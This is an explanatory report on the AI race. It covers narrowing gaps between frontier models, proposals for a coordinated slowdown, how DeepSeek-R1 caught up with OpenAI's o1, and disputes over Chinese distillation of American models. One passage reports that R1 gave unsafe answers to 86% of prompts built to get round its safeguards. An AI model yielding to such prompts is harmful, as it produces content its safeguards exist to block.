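Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the 10th shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Some of that could come from a few companies releasing many versions of their models, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4.

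Votes probably exaggerate the convergence, because many everyday questions, like the coffee-shop task, are too easy to reveal differences between the best models. That would explain why the ratings converged even though the lag in months has shown no clear trend, at least since early 2025.

### One laboratory or all of them

A laboratory that slows down alone will therefore lose first place within weeks or a few months. Many people inside the industry take this as a reason not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They say that no laboratory can slow down by itself because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

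In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by continuing, whatever the others do, so they all continue even though they would all prefer that everyone stopped. How well the comparison fits depends on what a company loses by dropping out of first place. It may not lose many customers straight away. Raman and colleagues also looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and found that 70% of the traffic went to models within 150 Arena points of the leader. A model 150 points behind would lose about seven in ten votes against the leader. However, OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI use, and its customers can switch models unusually easily.

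If several leaders slow down together, the lead that matters is the one over the best developer outside the group. The table below shows how much difference this makes, using Epoch's scores from 1 September 2026, when Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the last column converts the lead into time at that rate.

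| Who slows down | Best model from anyone else | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | Time to make up the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 0.8 | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
| All American developers | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.2 | 4.4 months |
| All American and Chinese developers | Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral, France) | 20.0 | 17 months |

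Given the uncertainty in the scores, the three weeks could easily be zero, and the 4.4 months could be off by two or three months. The table is also based on the doubtful assumption that followers would keep advancing at the frontier's speed without a leader to learn from.

If Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed down, having Google and the other American companies join them would not have added to the time available. Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta all had best scores between 155 and 157.5. Three of those six are Chinese, including Moonshot, which had the highest score, so the time would have stayed at 4.4 months unless the Chinese companies also joined. Including Google would still have made sense, because it has moved from the middle of that group to the top before.

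### The objection from smaller developers

Companies outside the leading group worry that a general freeze would keep them there. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR story from September 2026, quotes several of them. David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if the whole industry froze, whoever had the strongest model at the time would dominate the market.

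Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, made a similar point, saying that a slowdown companies arrange privately would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, thinks the smaller companies would sell themselves to the big ones or close.

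Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, though the leaders also have one in a freeze. Bellamy's six months is his own estimate. The objection is sound if a freeze stops every developer where it is, but much weaker against a limit on how capable models may become. If that limit were set at the leaders' present level, a developer six months behind could keep improving until it caught up, while the leaders waited. A pause by the leaders alone would help the smaller companies even more.

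The complaint that a slowdown locks in the order of developers therefore conflicts with the complaint that it lets rivals catch up. The exception is a freeze that binds Cohere but not Moonshot or DeepSeek, because smaller Western companies would then stay behind the American leaders while the Chinese developers pulled ahead of them.

Competition law may prevent AI developers from privately agreeing to slow down. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a US federal court, accusing them of an illegal deal to slow AI development. The plaintiffs say the deal will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for.

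Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed that the US and Chinese governments negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can make sure that advanced AI stays under human control. This roughly corresponds to the last row of the table, where the nearest developer outside the agreement is 17 months behind. But Epoch's scores don't include a model from Bellamy's institute, and if his estimate is right, the nearest outsider is in Abu Dhabi and only six months behind.

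## How did DeepSeek-R1 match OpenAI's o1 within months?

OpenAI released o1-preview, a new kind of model, in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did about as well as the finished o1 in mathematics and coding. Outsiders can study this catch-up in more detail than any other. DeepSeek published how it trained R1, so they can work out roughly how much of the catch-up depended on OpenAI.

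### From o1-preview to R1

o1-preview was the first *reasoning model*, a language model that has learned to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. In its announcement on 12 September 2024, OpenAI explained that it had taught the model to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning. It also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think.

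OpenAI did not disclose how it built o1, including the model's size, training questions and algorithm. It also hid the model's intermediate steps from users and showed them a summary instead, partly so that competitors couldn't copy the steps. Rivals knew which kind of training had worked, and how well, but had to work out how to do it.

OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 came 4.3 months after o1-preview but less than seven weeks after the full o1. The longer figure is more realistic, because OpenAI already had an unfinished o1 in September and published its scores next to o1-preview's. OpenAI had also announced a much stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out.

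R1 was probably not a lucky accident, since several other companies released reasoning models at nearly the same time. Alibaba's Qwen team published QwQ-32B-Preview in November, Google released a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in December, and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 in the same week as R1. Some of the labs that followed o1 used several times less computing power for training, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

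### R1-Zero

Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek described the training in a 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, which they later expanded. They published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature in September 2025.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model it had already pretrained. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. It was a strong starting point. V3, the ordinary chat model DeepSeek made from it, solved 39% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9%.

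Guo and colleagues made a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual step of fine-tuning the base model, V3-Base, on examples of good answers. They gave V3-Base questions and told it to reason before answering. A program gave a reward if a mathematical answer matched the reference answer or if code passed its tests, and an equally weighted reward if the model put its reasoning in the right place. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The questions included competition mathematics, programming problems, science questions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

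An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) turned the rewards into changes to the model's parameters. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares the reward r_i of each attempt with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has a large effect. If all attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

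The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to increase this quantity:

J = average over attempts of [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_i ]

Here ρ_i is the probability that the updated model would write attempt i, divided by the probability that the old model would. J goes up when good attempts become more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip function limits ρ_i to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so making a good attempt more likely stops raising J once ρ_i reaches 1 + ε. D_i measures how far the model has drifted from a saved copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β to a small value, 0.001, and replaced the saved copy every 400 steps.

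The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is hard when the model may change its approach later in the answer. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's tests, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO only after careful tuning. DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1-preview, so this part of R1 did not come from OpenAI.

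R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer. Late in training, the model began to write "wait" and go back over its work far more often, with the sharpest increase after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues call this an "aha moment". At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and they credit that change with a jump in both length and score. The longer limit may therefore explain part of the seemingly spontaneous shift in the model's behavior.

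### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but it mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing. DeepSeek fixed this by going back to V3-Base and alternating between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness in which another model judges the answers.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
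|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base with rule-checked rewards | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with rule-checked rewards and a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 87.6 |

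Most training examples came from DeepSeek's own models. For Dev1, R1-Zero wrote several answers to each question. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable ones and had V3 tidy them up. For Dev3, about 600,000 of the examples were answers by the previous model, again filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and some came from V3's earlier fine-tuning.

In the last stage, models that predict human preferences supplied part of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, explains that the model's reasoning had to be solid before DeepSeek could safely add these less reliable rewards. DeepSeek used them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. With longer training, the preference score kept rising while results on programming contests got worse.

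R1-Zero already had most of the mathematical ability, and the later stages mainly produced a model that people would want to use. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a Qwen model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. Once a strong reasoning model exists, other developers can get much of its ability through fine-tuning, a cheaper kind of training.

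### R1 and o1 side by side

The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint compares R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty using o1 from mainland China, so the two companies may have run the tests differently.

| Test | What it covers | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (%) | Competition mathematics, easier | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
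| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | Recent programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | Fixing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | Difficult science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (%) | Short factual questions | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

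R1 matched o1 on mathematics and programming contests, but the models could have seen some of the problems in their training text. DeepSeek removed about six million passages that overlapped with mathematics tests, but its filter couldn't catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, is a better check because it took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%, so most of R1's ability did not come from having seen the problems before.

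R1's match with o1 on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that DeepSeek caught up, because o1 did not lead on that benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model from October 2024, scored higher, at 50.8%. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long. Software engineering was also one of the two areas where CAISI found DeepSeek furthest behind in 2025.

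R1 was well behind o1 on factual questions. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems probably teaches a model few facts, so a rival needs a better base model to close that gap. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators.

R1 was also much less safe than o1. When DeepSeek tested both models with prompts designed to get round their safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 12% for o1. With DeepSeek's external filter on, R1's rate fell to 4%, but people who download the model can run it without the filter.

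### What R1 cost

In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed a training cost of $294,000 for R1. This covers 147,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, the later reinforcement learning for $82,000, and generating training examples for $10,000.

The $294,000 figure leaves out the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reinforcement learning was therefore about 5% of the combined cost. The figure also leaves out salaries, preliminary experiments on a smaller model, and methods DeepSeek tried and abandoned, such as having the model search through many possible chains of reasoning. Such experiments use most of the computing budget at AI companies, according to Epoch AI.

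Epoch estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Even if that guess is right, it shows only that DeepSeek used less computation to train one model, and DeepSeek may not have had the same advantage in its research as a whole. Epoch thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.

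### Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025, news reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. If it did, R1 is weaker evidence of what a follower can do on its own.

During peer review at Nature, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. It acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from the web, which contains text written by AI. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint adds that some of the pages held many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have indirectly picked up knowledge from those models.

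V3-Base's training text almost certainly did not include o1's reasoning. DeepSeek says the text ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. After the release, OpenAI hid the model's intermediate steps from users. The training text could have included answers from older models such as GPT-4.

DeepSeek also tried its method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1-preview. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. This is far below R1's score, but it shows that the method works on a model that was never trained on text from o1.

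Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, said he couldn't be 100% sure that R1 hadn't learned from OpenAI's examples. But based on other labs' attempts to reproduce the method, he thought DeepSeek probably hadn't needed those examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's denial that it had used them as convincing as anything a publication could offer.

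Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's models wrote some of R1's training examples, because DeepSeek has not published its training data. The denial reported by Scientific American covers reasoning examples but not the 200,000 others. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models, but that is little evidence of how DeepSeek made R1 in 2024. Most likely, DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that the approach worked, picked up some general knowledge from older OpenAI models through text on the web, and developed R1's reasoning ability on its own.

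### How long o3 took to match

R1's success did not mean that followers would match the next model as quickly. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and DeepSeek updated R1 on 28 May. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, the update brought R1 "back in close range" of the best closed models. If close range counts as a match, it took six weeks, but the report doesn't measure the remaining distance.

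Catching up took longer by the Epoch Capabilities Index. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came within about a point of o3 in late July 2025, a little over three months after o3's release, and the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Google was the first other company to beat o3, with Gemini 3 Pro, so every Chinese developer took more than seven months to beat it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had passed o3 by April 2026, a year after o3's release.

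Part of the difference between the o1 and o3 lags comes from how people measured the match. R1 matched o1 on mathematics and coding, where it was strongest, while Epoch's index covers a wider range of tests. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, although the version it released in April 2025 was not identical. Counting from the announcement adds about four months to each o3 lag.

### Is R1 a typical case?

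DeepSeek could match o1 quickly partly because it had already trained a base model, which was the most expensive step. Training R1-Zero and then R1 took 278 hours in total on 512 chips, or less than twelve days. A follower that also needs a new base model would need much longer. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run might take, even for a company that already knows the method.

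A weaker laboratory couldn't have done the same. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Scores improved with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

Reasoning was also an unusually good method to copy because, according to Epoch, it improved models much more for a given amount of computing power than most innovations do. Grading the models' answers was easy too, because a program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. A method that needs human judgement, or tests that take hours, would be slower to reproduce.

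An advantage that comes from having more chips is harder to copy. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, which got much of its strength from a very large pretraining run, although followers also had less experience in 2023. Reinforcement learning was a small part of R1's cost, so companies with more chips could do much more of it.

Matching one model takes less computing power than matching everything a leader does with its chips. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim, who studies computing power at the research institute RAND, compares it to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or serve as many customers as a company with more. He put America's total computing power at roughly ten times China's.

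DeepSeek then made its method available to everyone, including the leaders. By submitting its models to peer review, DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. Sun said that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a lead lasts when it comes from a new method that takes little compute to test and the follower already has a strong base model, but not when the lead comes from an advantage in chips.

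## How much does distillation give a follower?

DeepSeek probably developed R1's reasoning ability largely on its own. In 2026, American companies and officials accused DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers of distillation, or training later models on the answers of Claude and its rivals. In small experiments, distillation produces large gains from very little data, but nobody has measured how much it adds to a model near the frontier. Estimates in months, such as the 6.5 months that ChinaTalk quotes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are extrapolated from small models and computing budgets.

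### How distillation works

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tried about the simplest version of distillation possible. They had a stronger model, the *teacher*, answer all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 once each. The teacher was DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning in full. About 85% of its answers were right, and the researchers kept the wrong ones too.

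The third step was to train a weaker model, the *student*, on those answers. The student was Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. This kind of training works like pretraining, but on text that the teacher has written. It changes the student's parameters to reduce

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th fragment of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigned to that fragment given everything before it. A fragment the student gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the total, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. The largest corrections therefore come where the teacher wrote something the student was unlikely to write. Hu and colleagues made five passes through the 920 answers.

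A developer that wants more than a copy adds a fourth step, its own reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues stopped before this step, but they expect a distilled model to gain more from it than an untrained one. One reason, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, is that a model that has already studied good solutions solves more of the practice problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

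Hu and colleagues compared their student with three models that other researchers had built from the same base model using reinforcement learning alone.

| Model | Training questions | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no further training | None | 16.8 | 34.9 |
| SimpleRL-32B, reinforcement learning | 8,000 | 27.3 | 48.4 |
| ORZ-32B, reinforcement learning | 57,000 | 41.9 | 57.7 |
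| DAPO-32B, reinforcement learning | 17,000 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 60.0 |

The distilled model did best on both tests, even though it was trained only on mathematics questions and GPQA Diamond covers science. Hu and colleagues point out that the numbers of questions aren't directly comparable, because each of the distilled model's 920 came with a worked solution from a model that had already been through the expensive training. The distilled model stayed well below R1, which scores about 80% on the same exam.

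The student had picked up R1's way of reasoning. Its AIME answers were 12 times as long as the base model's and full of words like "wait" and "alternatively", which the reinforcement-learning models almost never wrote. When Hu and colleagues blocked those words, the student's score fell from 61% to 50%, about the same as the best of the other three. In some answers it wrote the equivalent phrases in Chinese instead.

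Hindustan Times reported a case with far more data. A small DeepSeek model went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. The article credits a study from July 2026 but doesn't name the model or the test. The final score is close to the 46.5% that *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model on the 2024 AIME. The starting score is less certain. The same paper reports 1.9% for the Alibaba mathematics model that DeepSeek started from, and 9.4% for Alibaba's general-purpose model of that size. Base models often answer in odd formats, so their scores depend a lot on how the tester words the question. The gain was between 30 and 45 points, depending on the baseline.

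### Why copying a skill is cheaper than learning it

R1-Zero learned nothing from a question when all 16 of its attempts were wrong. If a model solves a problem only once in a hundred tries, all 16 attempts will fail 85% of the time. Even a success teaches it little, because the reward applies to the whole answer and doesn't show which steps mattered. A teacher model's worked solution always provides a correction at every word fragment.

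Hu and colleagues also needed far less text. They used 920 answers written by R1, whereas one pass through 57,000 questions at 16 attempts each generates 912,000.

Leading developers have no stronger model to copy, so they have to improve their models by slower methods. According to Hindustan Times, American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that distils skips much of this trial and error by training on text that the leader's servers generate. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer to one expensive query and train on it many times.

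Developers can also use a strong model to write practice tasks, clean up existing data and grade a student model's attempts, according to CNAS. Grading matters most for skills that a simple program can't check. For example, it takes a very capable model to judge whether another model has rewritten a large piece of software in a new programming language without breaking anything.

### What the follower still has to supply

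A student model learns much more from distillation if it was already strong. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen models of five sizes after training on the same 1,000 or so worked examples. The models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters each solved 2 of 30 AIME problems, while the 7-billion model solved 3, the 14-billion model 7 and the 32-billion model 11. More data can partly make up for a model's small size, since DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion model solved 12 after training on the 800,000 examples.

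*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that small models improve more when they train on shorter, simpler chains of reasoning than on the long ones a strong model writes. A follower that is far behind may therefore learn less from each of the leader's answers than one that is close.

A follower that uses distillation must still pay for its own pretraining, which made up most of R1's cost, and for any reinforcement learning it adds. The analysts Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman want the US government to punish distillation, but they concede that the size of its benefit is disputed. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, they note that another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training data, and the result isn't always a better model.

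All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and tested mainly mathematics. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is almost a hundred times larger, and its developers care most about programming and long tasks. According to CNAS, measuring the effect at that scale would require training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models are closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but this could be because their developers distilled those skills or because they put scarce resources into skills that customers pay for.

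### How much Chinese developers collected

The largest figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, are much higher.

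| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None reported | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
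| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. DeepSeek's count averages roughly 860,000 a day, nearly six times its entire February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic's June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

It is hard to tell how much training material this represents. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion word fragments. Epoch AI estimated that the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 contained 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that even divided among the three Chinese companies, the total was orders of magnitude larger than R1's dataset. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, which is closer to one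 order of magnitude. But MiniMax had about four fifths of the total, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain one to four billion fragments, less than it used for R1.

Some exchanges also produced nothing to imitate. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer some of their own customers' requests.

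According to the February disclosure, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. Collecting the data is therefore a small part of a lag of several months. Most of that time presumably goes into training and whatever the follower has to work out for itself.

### Accusations and replies

Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with the companies it accuses and used the February disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip sales to China. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its counts. Its critics also point out that it paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). That weakens Anthropic's moral position but doesn't affect whether its counts are right.

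Other American organisations have made similar accusations. OpenAI warned US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was copying American models, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). On 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been copying them since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). These agencies belong to a government that competes with China, so they are not neutral either.

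China's commerce ministry says the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba didn't respond to a request for comment in June from the state-run Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September.

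The best evidence from outside the dispute is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published in November 2026 and carried by the Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Chinese researchers openly describe using US models to train their own. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese.

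The review shows that distillation from American models is widespread in China and has spread from universities to companies, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts. The published projects it describes are small, and most trained models for particular uses rather than frontier models. Distillation is legal, Reuters notes, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The exchange counts can't settle the disagreement because they only measure how much the developers collected, not how much their models improved as a result.

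### The defences of 2026

American companies spent much of 2026 trying to make distillation harder. In February Anthropic described software that looks for suspicious patterns of requests, stricter checks on certain types of account, and information sharing with other laboratories. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* says that the new safeguards launched with Claude Fable 5 in June covered three classes of misuse, including distillation. Some of these safeguards were invisible to users, and Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology for making them invisible.

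By September, Anthropic was giving users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, because a summary is less useful for training. It could also require identity checks from accounts that showed signs of abuse. It then began charging for requests that Claude refuses when it detects distillation, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning since o1, and its testers' success at recovering that reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, ChinaTalk reports.

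Anthropic says its newest measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99% and may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. Its willingness to give up revenue suggests that it believes distillation matters. The 90 to 99% figure is an early estimate by the company that sells the protected product, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects.

Even a cut of that size would leave 2 to 19 million exchanges from a volume like the 190 million in the September disclosure, and the upper figure is more than the whole February total. Hu and colleagues' result with 920 examples also suggests that the benefit doesn't shrink in proportion to the data, at least for a narrow skill. A distiller that lost 90% of its supply would presumably keep the most valuable 10%.

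Some collection continues, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the new safeguards. One company's defences can also push attackers towards another's models. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards were too strong, then turned to models it judged easier to copy. Hiding the reasoning helps most in subjects like mathematics, where the visible answer may be a single number, and less in programming, where the visible answer is the code itself. Even if American models are closed off, other followers can still distil the Chinese open-weight models that have already learned from them.

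The defences may slow followers down considerably without cutting them off. The first models that Chinese developers train entirely under the new restrictions will be a better test than Anthropic's percentage.

### Can a follower overtake by copying?

Many argue that copying can close the gap but never reverse it. Hindustan Times compares the Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If that is right, a leader that slows down will also slow its followers.

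The training formula supports the view that distillation is pure imitation. The student's loss is lowest when it gives every word fragment the same probability as the teacher does, so the best it can do is copy the teacher. The copy also arrives late, because the follower can't start until the leader has released something to copy.

Distilled models can beat a teacher on particular tests. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) describes NTele-R1-32B, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters that scored 81.9% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for R1, one of the teachers in the study. On the 2025 AIME the scores were 77.3% and 70%. R1 stayed ahead on MATH-500, an easier set of problems. The 2024 gap is less than one question in 30, and the 2025 gap shrinks to about two points using the 75% that R1 scored elsewhere. Still, a model with about a twentieth of R1's parameters roughly matched it at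 competition mathematics.

A developer can train its student on better work than the teacher produces on average by filtering out the teacher's wrong answers. R1, for example, got about 15% of Hu and colleagues' training questions wrong. The developer can also combine several teachers, using each for what it does best.

Reinforcement learning is a more general way to surpass the teacher, because it rewards right answers whether or not the teacher could have found them. In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on mathematics averaged 36% across eight sets of competition problems. Versions trained with reinforcement learning averaged 40% after 100 steps and 50% after 1,200. The water-skier comparison is weak because Chinese developers, unlike a skier, can move forward on their own, with their own researchers, methods and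 chips. A follower could distil until it was close behind and then keep improving through its own work.

No follower has yet set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That could be because copying keeps followers behind or because they have much less computing power. We can't tell which from the results so far, so it is unclear whether a follower that relies on distillation could overtake the leader.

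The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned in their paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

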